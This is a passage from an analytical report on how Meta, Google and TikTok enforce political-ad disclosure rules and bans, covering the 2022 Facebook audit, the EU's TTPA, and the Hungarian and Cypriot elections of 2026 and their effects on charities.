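That figure leaves out the 29.5 million ordinary ads that Facebook rightly left alone. With those included, Facebook wrongly took down only about 0.14% of non-political ads, far below the 1% false-positive rate in the worked example. More than half of its takedowns were still wrong, because ordinary ads were so much more common than undeclared political ones. The low catch rate is harder to excuse, because these political ads came from the pages of parties and politicians, many of which had told Facebook what they were.

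### Why the United States looked best

Facebook missed 0.85% of the ads from self-described political pages in the United States, compared with 45% in Malaysia, 37% in North Macedonia and 34% in Argentina. Le Pochat and colleagues suggest that Facebook's software may have had too little training data in some languages and may have failed to recognize topics that are sensitive only in some countries. They could not determine the cause because the countries also differed in other ways, such as whether an election was under way.

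The study's own counts point to another explanation for the American figure, which is that advertisers declared nearly all their ads themselves and Facebook's detection contributed very little. These percentages are shares of all ads from political pages, including declared ones. Across all the study's lists, American political actors declared about 99% of their ads. Of the 11,356 they did not declare, Facebook caught 416, or 3.7%, slightly worse than its worldwide rate.

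### The pause after the 2020 election

Facebook then turned its disclosure rule into a ban. It refused new political ads in the United States in the week before the election on 3 November 2020, and all political ads from the day after it until 4 March 2021.

Some advertisers stopped declaring their political ads. Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 pages that had run only declared political ads before the election and then ran 71,426 undeclared ads after it. Five of these advertisers were among the 75 that Facebook caught most often over the study. They sold T-shirts with political messages or campaigned on civil rights and the environment. Facebook took down 3% of the ads they ran after the election. A US senator who had run for president and spent almost $10 million on ads also ran undeclared ones during the pause.

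The 71,426 ads were judged very likely political from their pages' history, so some may not have been. The number is also small compared with the 1.9 million American political ads in the data, most of which ran before the vote. The pause probably stopped most political advertising, but it relied on advertisers to declare their ads as political. A campaign that followed the rule could not advertise to voters on Facebook, while a competitor that did not declare its ads usually could.

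### Five gaps, and what the audit could not see

Le Pochat and colleagues attribute these results to five gaps. Facebook's software apparently did not use clear signals of political intent, especially the category a page had chosen for itself. Penalties came late and had little effect. Enforcement was uneven between countries. The policy was ambiguous, especially on social issues, and was spread over many separate help pages. The public archive was incomplete, because an ad that Facebook failed to identify as political was no longer publicly visible once it stopped running, and the public never learned who had paid for it.

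Facebook caught half of the undeclared political ads it removed within about two days, but users had seen the removed ads more than two billion times in total before they were taken down. Of the 75 advertisers caught most often, 22 began to declare more of their ads, but 12 of those did so only temporarily. All 75 kept advertising. Pages with a detected violation were less likely to disappear from Facebook during the study (3.3%) than pages in general (7.2%).

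Researchers who use the archive can correct only some of its errors. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) collected 56,224 ads from it for *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election*, and about 16% contained none of the 43 political keywords they searched for. They could filter those ads out, but they could not recover political ads that nobody had flagged.

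The audit was limited to advertisers with at least one ad marked as political, so it left out any page that never declared a political ad and was never caught. The portal failed to load more than about 7,800 ads at a time for any one page, and a comparison with the archive's data feed showed that the researchers had missed about a million political ads. They applied the American false-positive rate to the whole world, though Facebook may have done worse elsewhere. They also counted the ads Facebook missed only among obvious political actors, where detection should be easiest. The researchers think these choices make Facebook look better than it was.

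However, the 4.9% catch rate makes Facebook's enforcement look worse than it was, because the researchers could not see the ads that Facebook stopped before they ran. The rate covers only the second check, on ads that had already passed the first. Facebook reported rejecting about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States in the months before the 2020 election because the advertiser had not completed the authorisation process. That number may count some ads more than once, and nobody outside the company can say how many of the rejections were correct. Facebook's system as a whole caught a larger share than 4.9%, but outsiders cannot calculate that share.

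### Europe in 2024

Two years after the Facebook audit, Bouchaud and Liénard (2024) reached similar results by a different method in *Beyond the Guidelines*. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish every ad they show in the EU, political or not, and the study used this archive to examine 16 EU countries. It estimated that Meta, Facebook's parent company, detected and acted on only 7.7% of undeclared political ads. Over 60% of the ads that Meta did treat as political fell outside its own guidelines.

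*No Embargo In Sight* (Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin, 2024), a report on an earlier version of the study, explains the method. The researchers labelled more than 3,000 ads by hand in 14 languages, following Meta's definition and resolving doubtful cases in Meta's favour. They trained a language model on these examples and ran it on 30 million ads from January and February 2024. For each country they also read 100 ads that Meta had moderated and 100 that advertisers had declared. The model classed 66% of political ads as undeclared. Meta caught 22.8% of the undeclared ads in Ireland, the only English-speaking country in the study, and 3.9% in Hungary.

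The exact share that Meta missed is uncertain. Bouchaud gives it as 95.2% in a list of publications and 92.3% in the later abstract. The estimate also depends on a classifier, and because political ads are rare, even a low error rate could distort it. In an interview with CNRS News, *Russian propaganda floods Europe's social networks* (2024), Bouchaud put political ads at about 2% of the 30 million. If the researchers' model had mislabelled 1% of the commercial ads as political, it would have added nearly 300,000 false cases to about 600,000 real ones, and the false cases would have been counted as political ads that Meta missed.

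But a simpler check, which used no classifier, also suggests that Meta missed most undeclared political ads. Of 293 such ads in France that named President Macron, Meta moderated 16.3%. It sometimes moderated one ad and left up identical copies. The 2022 audit didn't use a classifier to find missed ads either, and its catch rate of 4.9% is close to the European rate.

Meta had trouble enforcing content-based rules as well. It forbade ads that used a public figure's image to deceive people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Facebook failed to block thousands of political ads peddling false information* (2024) describes an account that had posted 537 ads, of which Meta had removed 38. Meta had flagged fewer than 3% of the ads in that investigation as political. Its enforcement was much stronger in the UK than in some other countries.

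### What a tick-box does to a ban

Self-declaration had already failed in Brazil's 2018 election. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (Silva et al., 2020) found ads that carried the disclaimer required by Brazilian election law but that the advertisers had never declared to Facebook as political. Facebook's archive omitted these ads, even though they were labeled as political for the public.

If advertisers declare a share *d* of their political ads and the platform catches a share *t* of the rest, the share that escapes is (1 − *d*)(1 − *t*). For the political actors in the 2022 audit, *d* was about 95.3% and *t* was 4.9%, so about 4.5% escaped. If Facebook had detected nothing, 4.7% would have escaped. In the European study, *d* was only 34% and *t* was 7.7%, so about 61% escaped. The two studies cover different advertisers, since the European one includes any business or charity with an ad on a social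 issue. Even so, the catch rates were almost equally poor, and the results differed because advertisers in the European study declared a much smaller share of their ads.

A ban gives advertisers a stronger reason not to declare that an ad is political. Under Facebook's ordinary rule, an advertiser who declared a political ad had to show identification and accept a label, and the ad then ran. During the pause, an advertiser who declared the ad could not run it. Advertisers who obey a ban withdraw their ads, and the rest have every reason to leave the political-ad box unchecked. The platform must then find the remaining political ads by examining what advertisers submit, which in practice means using a classifier. A category ban that relies on self-declaration therefore stops advertisers who are willing to break it only when the classifier detects their ads.

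False positives carry over to a ban, where they do more harm. Under the disclosure rule, a health charity that Facebook wrongly flagged could complete the authorisation process, add a disclaimer and run its ad again, but under a ban it can only appeal or reword the ad. Meta's ban on "political, electoral and social issue ads" (*Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, 2025) has this problem because it covers social issues, which the readers in the 2022 audit had disagreed about most.

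A platform can avoid some of these errors by checking who the advertiser is. Candidates in Brazil's 2020 municipal elections gave Facebook a registration number that also appeared on the electoral court's public list. Facebook could have checked these numbers against the list, but it missed 7,607 ads from registered candidates and parties. Le Pochat and colleagues recommend using simple rules of this kind alongside automated review. Treating every ad from a listed political page as political would have caught all 116,963 misses they counted, though they expect some advertisers to respond by choosing an unrelated page category. A register of candidates would also leave out other sellers of political material, such as the shops that kept selling political T-shirts during the pause.

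## What happened when Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU?

In the autumn of 2025, Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the European Union. The law that prompted the bans still allows political ads as long as they carry labels. The bans cover 27 countries and have no end date, whereas Facebook's pause after the 2020 US election lasted four months in one country. Researchers have followed two national elections under the bans, in Hungary in April 2026 and in Cyprus a month later.

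### A law about labels

The law is the EU regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, or TTPA, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, every political ad, online or on paper, must carry a clear label and disclose who paid for it, what it cost and, if it was targeted, the intended audience. Details of online ads will also go into a public EU repository. The Commission opened a pilot version on 12 October 2026.

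The regulation also bars advertisers from using sensitive personal data, such as political beliefs or ethnicity, to choose an audience. Sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for political ads in the three months before an election or referendum, according to *Meta to Halt Paid Political Advertising Across the EU Starting October 6*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) reproduces the regulation's definition of a political ad. An ad counts if it is by, for or on behalf of a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or a government minister, unless it is purely private or commercial. Anyone else's ad counts if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or a law. A platform can identify most political actors by checking who the advertiser is, as it would under a user-class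 ban, but someone has to read other advertisers' ads to judge their purpose.

### Why the companies left

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU, and did so on 22 September 2025. Meta announced the same decision in July 2025 and stopped delivering political ads at 6 p.m. Central European Time on 6 October, according to Sours's (2025) notice to developers, *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics*. TikTok had banned political ads worldwide in 2019. Who Targets Me's *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* notes that Microsoft had also left the European market for political ads.

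Meta blamed its withdrawal on "significant operational challenges and legal uncertainties". It described an "impossible choice" between stopping and offering a product that would not work for advertisers or users and might still not comply. Meta and Google made much the same argument, according to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026). An article published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argues that the choice was not impossible, since Meta made it.

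The complaint about uncertainty had some basis. The Commission finalised its guidance two days before most of the obligations began to apply, according to Bird & Bird's *The EU Political Advertising Regulation*. Separate guidelines on the use of personal data were still in early drafting on 27 March 2026, about two weeks before Hungary voted, according to *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026) from the EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection authorities.

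Meta already did much of what the TTPA requires. It made political advertisers identify themselves and published their spending and targeting in a public library. The law's limits on targeting were a bigger change, and Meta called them a threat to personalised advertising. Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political ads, thinks the platforms would probably have stayed if the law had required only transparency and verification. Nobody can test that now, but it fits Meta's complaints better than the idea that labelling ads was too difficult.

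Both companies replaced labelled political ads with use-domain bans that have some user-class elements. Google forbids everything the TTPA counts as political, and any ad that features a party, a candidate or elected officeholder at national or European level, or a referendum campaign. Public bodies can apply for an exemption to run official information not designed to influence a vote. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* bans the kinds of ads that advertisers previously had to declare, including those on social issues. The only exception is for election authorities announcing when, where and how to vote.

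Both bans rely partly on what advertisers declare about their own ads. Google asks them whether they intend to run political ads and restricts those who answer yes. It was still collecting answers for existing campaigns in March 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable, a trade publication.

### Hungary's campaign on Facebook

Hungary was a hard test of the bans because its governing party, Fidesz, had come to depend on online ads. In the first nine months of 2025, the government, Fidesz and their allies spent 87% of the 4.1 billion forints (about €10.6 million) that went to political ads on Google and Meta, according to *The Houdini Ads*, by Krekó and Molnár of Political Capital, a research institute in Budapest. When the bans began, most of the large political advertisers disappeared from the ad libraries and the total volume of ads fell.

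Fidesz candidates soon began advertising on Facebook again. In January 2026, 14 of them placed 181 ads, and Meta removed 19 that it classified as political, according to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*. The other 162 carried no explicit party branding and promoted surveys, local events, government programmes or the candidates themselves. Meta had caught about one ad in ten, a detection rate little better than earlier audits had found when it still allowed political ads.

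That count was a snapshot, since Meta kept reclassifying ads after they launched. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (Civil Liberties Union for Europe, 2026) covers 456 ads that 20 Fidesz pages launched between 1 January and 11 February. Meta had classified 31% of these ads as political on 13 February and 71% three days later. Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking outlet, had published the January count on 10 February. The publicity may have prompted Meta to look again, but the dates alone can't prove it.

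Classifying ads as political does little to protect voters if it happens late. Between October and mid-February, the National Resistance Movement, a pro-government group, launched 94 ads for nine AI-generated videos, including a deepfake of the opposition leader Péter Magyar in a straitjacket. By mid-February Meta had labelled 89 of the ads (95%) as political, but the group had already spent at least 56 million forints (about €148,000) on them. The four most popular videos each got 10 to 28 million views, while comparable videos that the group did not advertise got 14,000 to 57,000.

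The bans also gave an advantage to parties that ignored them. In the six weeks when Fidesz pages ran 456 ads, the main opposition party, Tisza, ran none on its pages, and the smaller Democratic Coalition ran one. But measured in money, Fidesz's advantage had been far larger before the bans. Lakmusz journalists cited by UTS argue that the bans did more good than harm because they severely disrupted Fidesz's propaganda.

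A rough comparison of spending supports them. Government-affiliated advertisers had been spending about 400 million forints a month in 2025. From October to late March, the National Resistance Movement spent at least 73 million on Meta's services, or about 13 million a month, according to a later Liberties brief, also called *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026). Other groups advertised as well, and Meta doesn't publish spending for ads it never labels, so the true fall was smaller than these figures suggest, though it would take a great deal of hidden spending to close the gap.

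### The same video, again and again

Meta had problems besides failing to recognise political ads. *The Enforcement Gap*, by Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, followed four Facebook pages that aimed AI-generated videos at one constituency near Budapest with about 76,000 registered voters. The pages ran 662 ads in total, and nobody has identified their operators.

One page, Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), had no posts of its own and existed only to run ads. From 20 February to 10 April, it ran 121 ads for five videos. The videos praised a small satirical party, which denied any connection, and attacked the Tisza candidate. The researchers think the aim was probably to split the opposition vote. If so, it failed, since the satirical party got less than 1% of the vote and Tisza's candidate beat the one aligned with Fidesz.

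Meta classified all 121 ads as political and repeatedly stopped them, but the page had at least one ad running on each of those 50 days. Excluding the first ad for each video, 111 of the remaining 116 ads (96%) started on the day an earlier ad for the same video ended or the day after. This is not the rate at which removed ads came back, because the count includes ads that reached their planned end date, which often can't be told apart from removed ads in Meta's library, and because the operators often launched ads in batches. The continuous presence of ads over the 50 days is better evidence that the removals did not stop the campaign.

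Meta became much better at catching individual ads during the campaign. The counts below are for another of the four pages, which showed photorealistic AI videos of soldiers dying.

| Month in 2026 | Ads launched | Ads Meta removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70 | 1 | 1% |
| February | 233 | 175 | 75% |
| March | 76 | 65 | 86% |

Even at 86%, the campaign continued by moving to a new page. By 28 February, Meta had removed ten ads for one of the war videos as political. On the same day, a page that was one day old launched an ad with the identical video. That ad ran until 24 March and reached 76,831 accounts, about the number of voters in the constituency. Some of those accounts may belong to people who live elsewhere, since Meta infers location, but the ad clearly reached many people.

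Meta also treated identical ads differently. On 6 February the operators launched ten ads for the same 38-second video. Meta removed five within two to four days for violent content and left the other five up until 23 February. From late February it removed the same video under its rule on political ads.

A high catch rate may not be enough, because advertisers can repost removed ads. Suppose a platform removes every ad after *L* hours and the advertiser starts a copy *G* hours later. The message is then on display for *L*/(*L* + *G*) of the time. If removal takes 48 hours and the copy follows after 12, voters can see the message 80% of the time. If removal takes two hours instead, the share falls to about 14%. On election day, Meta took one to two hours to remove items that researchers reported, but several of Kutyakalandok's ads had lasted one to three days. The formula also assumes that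 the advertiser runs one ad at a time, and at one point Kutyakalandok had 17 running for a single video.

A platform can do more than remove ads one by one. It could refuse any copy of a video it has already removed, suspend the page, or look for other pages that run the same material. Voltsichina and colleagues saw no sign that Meta escalated in this way. Meta apparently treated each new ad as a separate case, and removals became a routine setback for the operators.

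Wrongly removing an ad does far more harm if the platform also blocks every copy or closes the advertiser's page. More than half of Facebook's takedowns in the 2022 audit were wrong, so automatically suspending pages after a single removal would have punished many car dealers. Suspending a page after dozens of removals for the same video is much less risky, because those decisions are unlikely to all be mistaken. The risk is still real if the same faulty classifier made them all, so a person should review the page first.

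### Cyprus counts its candidates' ads

Cyprus elected a new parliament on 24 May 2026. Researchers at the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory (MedDMO) used machine-learning tools and the official list of 753 candidates to search the ad libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for ads that named a candidate or party. The search went back to the day the TTPA took full effect. The researchers could not get the data they needed from X. Carolan (2026) describes the results in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* and interviews two of the researchers, Michael Sirivianos and Andreas Andreou.

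On Meta's platforms, the researchers found at least 2,457 ads that had passed the company's checks and reached voters. Candidates had bought many of them through their official accounts in the weeks before the vote, and one candidate kept advertising after 19 recorded violations. On TikTok, the researchers found 887 political ads from 67 advertisers, covering all 15 registered parties. On Google, they found one offending advertiser, with 15 ads filed under "Arts & Entertainment" or "Jobs & Education".

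A search by name misses any ad that hints at a candidate without naming one, so the counts are probably too low. They also don't measure how much influence each ad had. Some may have reached only a few hundred people, while others belonged to organised campaigns. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* describes five anonymous operations that ran more than 450 ads in total. One operation spread invented opinion polls in the last days before the vote. When a platform closed some of the accounts involved, others replaced them.

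Meta removed fewer than 1% of the ads while they were running. Then the researchers met the company through the EU's Rapid Response System, a channel for urgent reports about elections. In the next 30 hours, 687 takedown notices appeared, 172 times the previous one-day record of about four. TikTok had removed one ad in the 220 days up to 16 May, but removed 631 within five days of meeting the researchers.

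These surges strongly suggest that the ads were clear enough for the platforms to judge. Once someone gave Meta a list, it acted on hundreds of ads in little more than a day. Finding those ads had taken two researchers about a month each, with no money from the platforms. MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System* also concludes that the companies responded considerably faster to direct contact than to ordinary reporting.

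Researchers in Hungary had a similar experience with Meta, though they began reporting earlier. Political Capital reported 1,739 items, including ads, and Meta removed 73% of them, usually in under a day. It removed 61% of the ads. Lakmusz reported 86 links, and Meta removed 77% of them. Experts had already picked out these items, so the rates measure how Meta handled complaints, not how many ads it would have found unaided.

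Under the same ban, official campaigns ran almost no ads in Saxony-Anhalt, a German state that voted in September 2026. Who Targets Me found that the parties' spending and reach were effectively zero. A few hundred ads mentioned the parties, but they reached few people and very few came from official campaigns. Meta's enforcement was not obviously better in Germany, since some ads still got through. The German parties seem to have obeyed the rule, while many Cypriot candidates and one Hungarian party did not. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported that politicians' ads were still running in Ireland in September 2026, and MedDMO's *Malta general election 2026* (2026) reported ads that broke the platforms' rules.

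### Does checking the advertiser work better?

Google had 15 ads and Meta had 2,457, although the two companies' bans are nearly the same. The Cypriot researchers attribute the difference to what each company checks. Meta asks the buyer whether an ad is political and then examines the ad, but did not check whether the buyer was a candidate. Google verifies the account, which in their words "substantially constrained political-advertiser entry".

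The explanation fits what happened on Meta. If Meta had checked its advertisers against a public list of 753 names, it probably would not have sold ads to a candidate after 19 violations. Liberties reached the same view of Meta in Hungary, where the company usually classified ads by their content and seldom by who had placed them. Many Hungarian candidates had verified their identities with Meta under the old rules, so it could have blocked their accounts without reading their ads.

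Meta's rule would even have justified this, since the English version covers any ad by a candidate, whatever it contains. The Hungarian version can be read more narrowly, as covering a candidate's ad only if it aims to influence the election. Liberties doesn't know whether the difference is deliberate or a poor translation. Meta's practice in Hungary was closer to the narrow version, and it often allowed ads in which candidates presented themselves as sources of local information. In those cases, a ban that could have been a simple user-class rule depended on a judgement about content.

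The explanation is weaker for Google, mainly because of evidence from Hungary. Political Capital emailed Google to report 15 ads promoting the Hungarian government's "National Petition" campaign. Google removed none of them and sent no written reply, although Meta had removed substantially identical ads. In October 2025, the government and the prime minister's office had also run ads for a similar exercise, the National Consultation, and both companies had classified the ads as non-political.

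It was clear what the National Petition ads promoted without investigating who paid for them. Google may have accepted them as official information from a public authority, which its policy allows after an application, or it may have ignored the emails. Outsiders can't tell which, because Google didn't reply. Even when a platform knows who an advertiser is, it still has to decide whether the advertiser's message is political, and Google did this worse than Meta in this small sample.

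Other evidence from Hungary shows the limits of Google's classification. Krekó and Molnár found that Google filed recruitment ads for pro-government online groups under headings such as "Autos and Vehicles" and gave identical ads different labels. Google also asks advertisers to declare political ads, as Meta does, so the two companies differ less than the Cypriot explanation suggests.

Advertisers' preferences could account for part of the gap. Facebook is the leading platform for political communication in Hungary, and candidates with Facebook followers have an obvious reason to advertise to them. If Cypriot candidates had little interest in Google to begin with, verification would explain less of Google's low count. But preference can't fully explain the gap in Hungary, because Fidesz was the largest political advertiser on Google in the EU in the first half of 2024, according to an earlier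 monitoring brief by Liberties.

Google's library also makes its ads harder to count. Meta keeps removed ads in its public library, behind a warning, whereas Google takes them out altogether. Google's library also has no keyword search, so a researcher has to already know the advertiser. If Google had sold 500 political ads in Cyprus and removed 485, a researcher who searched afterwards could have found the same 15. Liberties found no well-documented evasion on YouTube during the Hungarian campaign, but warns that this may only be because outsiders can see so little there.

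The difference in penalties is another possible explanation. Under its policy, Google can suspend an advertiser's account after at least seven days' warning. In the Cypriot and Hungarian cases, Meta mostly acted against individual ads and let the advertisers continue. Advertisers have more reason to obey when they risk losing an account rather than an ad, even if both companies detect the same share of violations. The Cypriot count can't separate the effect of penalties from that of identity checks.

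The evidence supports checking the advertiser as a way to stop candidates who advertise under their own names. In Hungary, checking advertisers against a simple list of candidates would have blocked all 181 of the January ads. It would not have blocked ads from Kutyakalandok, whose operators were unknown, or from three lifestyle and local-news pages that promoted the justice minister, Bence Tuzson. Those pages ran 1,257 ads up to late January, and Meta classified 45 of them as political.

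A small case on TikTok shows the same limit. A Fidesz candidate's campaign video reached more than 200,000 users as a paid promotion because a civil association she had founded placed the ad, and TikTok's restrictions did not catch the association's account. To stop such ads, a platform has to find out who is really paying or go back to judging the content.

An identity check can also be too broad. A candidate who owns a bakery may want to advertise bread, and both the TTPA and Google's policy exempt purely commercial ads of that kind. But to apply the exemption, someone must look at the ad to see whether it is about bread. If the platform checked only a list of names, the baker would have to stop advertising during the campaign. That burden is modest, and an appeal to the platform could remove most of it, but it would be greater for the many other groups that the word "political" covers.

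### Fewer ads, and less to see

Outsiders know least about the political ads that get past Meta's ban. An undeclared ad now has none of the labels or spending data that declared ads on Facebook used to carry, unless Meta later decides that it was political.

Voltsichina and colleagues could still use the libraries to count each page's ads and see how many accounts they reached. But Meta's library shows only an ad's current classification. If a label changes between two checks, a researcher can't find out when Meta changed it or whether the ad was still running at the time. Voltsichina and colleagues saw labels appear on ads that had already ended, and could no longer document how those ads had been classified before. The library also doesn't show whether users saw a notice that a video was AI-generated.

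Google's withdrawal also affected its records of past political ads. The company closed its EU report on political ads but promised that past election ads would stay in its general library, subject to its retention rules. Liberties found that Google had moved 60–70% of the ads it once labelled political into other categories. An opinion article in The Irish Times (2025) accused Google of deleting an archive that had covered seven years of Irish elections and referendums. Google may have kept many of the ads, but researchers have lost the label that let them compare spending before and after the ban.

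TikTok's library was also unreliable in other ways. When Liberties searched it in early 2026 for Orbán and Magyar, the two men competing to lead Hungary, it returned no ads. A search for "Fidesz" returned 29, and the results changed with the dates entered. The lack of results for the two names could mean that TikTok's ban worked well in Hungary or that the search worked poorly. The count from Cyprus a few months later is some reason for caution about crediting the ban.

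The companies' own reports fill few of these gaps. Meta states in its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025 that it reviews every ad before publication, using both software and people, with an automatic 24-hour hold. It removed more than 11 million ads in Europe in that half-year, for all kinds of reasons, but this total doesn't show how many political ads it missed. Google's equivalent report marks every measure on political advertising in the code as "Not subscribed".

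The EU repository was meant to let the public look up political ads in one place. A platform that officially sells no political ads will have little to submit, even if many still run on it. In response to a consultation on the repository, Liberties argued that a formal ban should not release a platform from its duties under the TTPA. It has since asked the Commission to make platforms record the ads they reject or remove under their bans. Outsiders could then see where the bans had failed, but only in cases the platform had noticed.

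The repository does not capture some paid influence in any case. If a party rewards an influencer for an ordinary post and the platform earns nothing from it, the platform has no advertising transaction to record. Krekó and Molnár list investment in loyal influencers as one way pro-government groups adapted. How much money moved there is unknown, so the ban may have cut visible spending more than total spending.

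### Replies from the companies and the Commission

Meta told the Irish Times that it rejects non-compliant ads when it becomes aware of them. This matches what researchers in Hungary and Cyprus observed, and it is also their main complaint, because it leaves others to find the ads. Meta did not answer Carolan's questions about the Cypriot findings before publication. During the Hungarian campaign, Political Capital referred a network of 105 suspicious accounts to TikTok, which replied that it had detected no current violations and did not explain how it had checked.

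National authorities are responsible for enforcing much of the TTPA, but throughout the official campaign Hungary had no authority that could punish an advertiser for hiding a political ad. In January 2026, Mérték Media Monitor, a Hungarian media-policy group, asked the justice ministry which body would enforce the rules and what the penalties would be. The ministry answered that it "does not process data" on the matter.

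The European Commission can act against the platforms under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest ones to assess and reduce risks to elections. It has opened proceedings against TikTok over how TikTok enforces its ban on political ads, partly because of concerns about paid campaigns before Romania's cancelled presidential election. The Commission's published account of its work on the TTPA lists guidance, technical standards and the repository, but no penalties. In November 2026 it invited companies and others to a meeting to discuss early experience with the law, including legal clarity and easier compliance, according to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

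The Commission's strongest step so far concerns scam ads rather than political ads. On 3 December 2026, it provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from these ads, many of which used AI-generated images of public figures. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta lacked adequate measures against fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk. The Commission suggested that Meta verify its advertisers. Meta can still contest the findings, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. If Meta starts verifying every advertiser to stop scams, it will also have the names it needs to recognise most of the candidates on Cyprus's list.

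## Whom do advertising bans shut out by mistake?

Meta's EU ban covers ads on "social issues", so it applies to many advertisers who have never stood for election. Philea (2025), a network of European foundations, reports that Meta's guide of September 2025 lists civil and social rights, environmental policy, health, immigration, and political values and governance among these issues. The ban can therefore affect a refugee charity or a newspaper promoting a story about hospitals.

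The TTPA covers less, since an ad by anyone other than a political actor counts as political only if it is meant to influence a vote or a law. The European Fundraising Association (2025), which represents fundraising organisations in 19 countries, argued that donation appeals, advocacy campaigns and petitions all fall outside the regulation. That is plausible for most donation appeals but too broad for petitions, since a paid ad for a petition demanding a stricter climate law looks designed to influence that law. The TTPA would still allow the ad to run with a label.

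The table below applies both definitions to four invented ads. No court or regulator has ruled on them.

| Ad | Under the TTPA | Under Meta's ban |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate asks for votes | May run with a label | May not run |
| A charity seeks signatures for a new climate law | Probably political, so may run with a label | May not run |
| A charity asks for donations to help refugees | Probably not political, so needs no label | Probably may not run |
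| A shop advertises shoes | Needs no label | May run |

### A definition made for labels

Meta chose its wide definition in 2018 because, according to Who Targets Me, it wanted to verify more of the advertisers who might be trying to influence elections and policy. A charity that fell under the definition could still run ads if they carried a label, until October 2025, when Meta kept the broad category but banned the ads in it.

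In CIVICUS's *A regulation designed to make politics more transparent*, Anna Sienicka of TechSoup Europe, which helps non-profits use technology, explained why a platform might prefer a blanket ban. A platform that classes too few ads as political risks breaking the law and facing the consequences itself. If it classes too many as political, it restricts speech unnecessarily, but most of the harm falls on advertisers.

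Suppose a doubtful ad would earn Meta €50, but running it without a label would cost the company €5,000 if the ad turned out to be political. Since 1% of €5,000 is €50, Meta would lose money on average by running the ad if the chance of its being political were above 1%. It would therefore refuse an ad that was 98% likely not to be political, without counting the donations the charity would lose.

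The €5,000 figure may be too high. Who Targets Me thought in 2025 that no EU country was likely to act against an American platform under the TTPA, partly because of trade tensions with the United States. If so, fear of fines explains less of Meta's caution than the difficulty of sorting the ads does. According to Sienicka, Meta says it can't realistically separate commercial ads from ads for causes in 27 countries in real time. The disagreements among the readers in the 2022 audit give this claim some support.

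But Google faced the same law and based its ban mainly on the TTPA's definition, without a list of social issues, so a narrower ban was possible. Liberties still expected both companies' rules to block some civic campaigns that the TTPA does not cover.

### How much did charities lose?

Most of the early evidence consists of forecasts. A few days before the ban began, the European Fundraising Association reported that 73% of associations in Sweden expected it to harm their fundraising, advocacy and other communication. Who Targets Me predicted that Médecins Sans Frontières, UNICEF and the Red Cross would lose their Meta ads for aid to Gaza.

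The European Fundraising Association also surveyed 170 organisations in 12 EU countries. Most of those that responded said the TTPA was harming their freedom of expression and ability to operate, according to Adnuntius' *The TTPA Was Designed for Political Parties. NGOs Pay the Price*. Adnuntius, an advertising company, uses the result to recommend that charities buy ads on news sites instead. It does not give the exact percentage, the questions or how the association chose its sample. Organisations that had lost ads may have been more likely to answer, which would exaggerate the damage. The reported result is about the regulation, so it doesn't separate the law's effects from those of the platforms' bans. The survey suggests that complaints were common, but it can't show how much money or reach charities lost.

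Philippe Pailliart, president of the French charity federation France générosités, wrote in its *Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026) that Meta's advertising ban had seriously harmed many of the federation's members. Yet donations from individuals rose by 3.6% in 2025, according to the federation's *Baromètre de la générosité 2025* (2026), which covers 55 charities. They rose by 4.2% in the second half of the year, when the ban began, according to Don en Confiance, which certifies French charities.

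These figures make a general collapse in giving very unlikely, but they do little to show whether the ban did harm. The ban applied for only the last three months of the year, and donations might have risen faster without it. The 55 charities received more than €1.2 billion, an average of about €22 million each, so losses at small groups that depended on Facebook would barely affect the total. Pailliart noted that donations did not rise at every organisation.

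Large French charities also had little to lose. In 2024, the 20 France générosités members in one study devoted only 5% of their marketing and communication spending to digital channels. Across the French economy, digital channels received 29% of advertising spending. Most of the charities' remaining spending went on letters, telephone calls, street fundraising and traditional media. A charity that found its donors through Instagram or ran a single short campaign each year would have been much more exposed. Liberties points out that in some countries charities use short ad campaigns to compete for a share of taxpayers' money.

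Donation totals also leave out ads with other aims. Who Targets Me expected local governments to lose a way of telling residents about a new park or a public health programme. Counts of rejected ads, in turn, leave out organisations that held back before Meta had rejected anything. Hagar Ahmed, who manages digital content at the media organisation RNW Media, normally bought ads for its events without a second thought. In *Meta’s New Ad Ban Made Me Rethink How We Tell Our Stories*, Ahmed (2025) describes hesitating to do so for an event that October.

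A charity shut out by a category ban has weaker grounds for appeal than one that Meta has blocked in error. In November 2026 Breast Cancer Now, a British charity, complained that Meta had removed educational posts, including illustrations of the signs of breast cancer. According to Civil Society's *Meta offers breast cancer charities meeting after censorship complaint* (2026), Rebecca Stimson, Meta's director of public policy, apologised for "incorrect enforcement action" by a system that detects nudity, and Meta offered to meet breast cancer charities. Meta's rules allow such posts, so these were false positives. But Meta can block an EU charity's paid ad calling for better cancer care while applying its rules correctly. This is overbreadth, which only a change to the rule would fix.

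### La Croix and its certification

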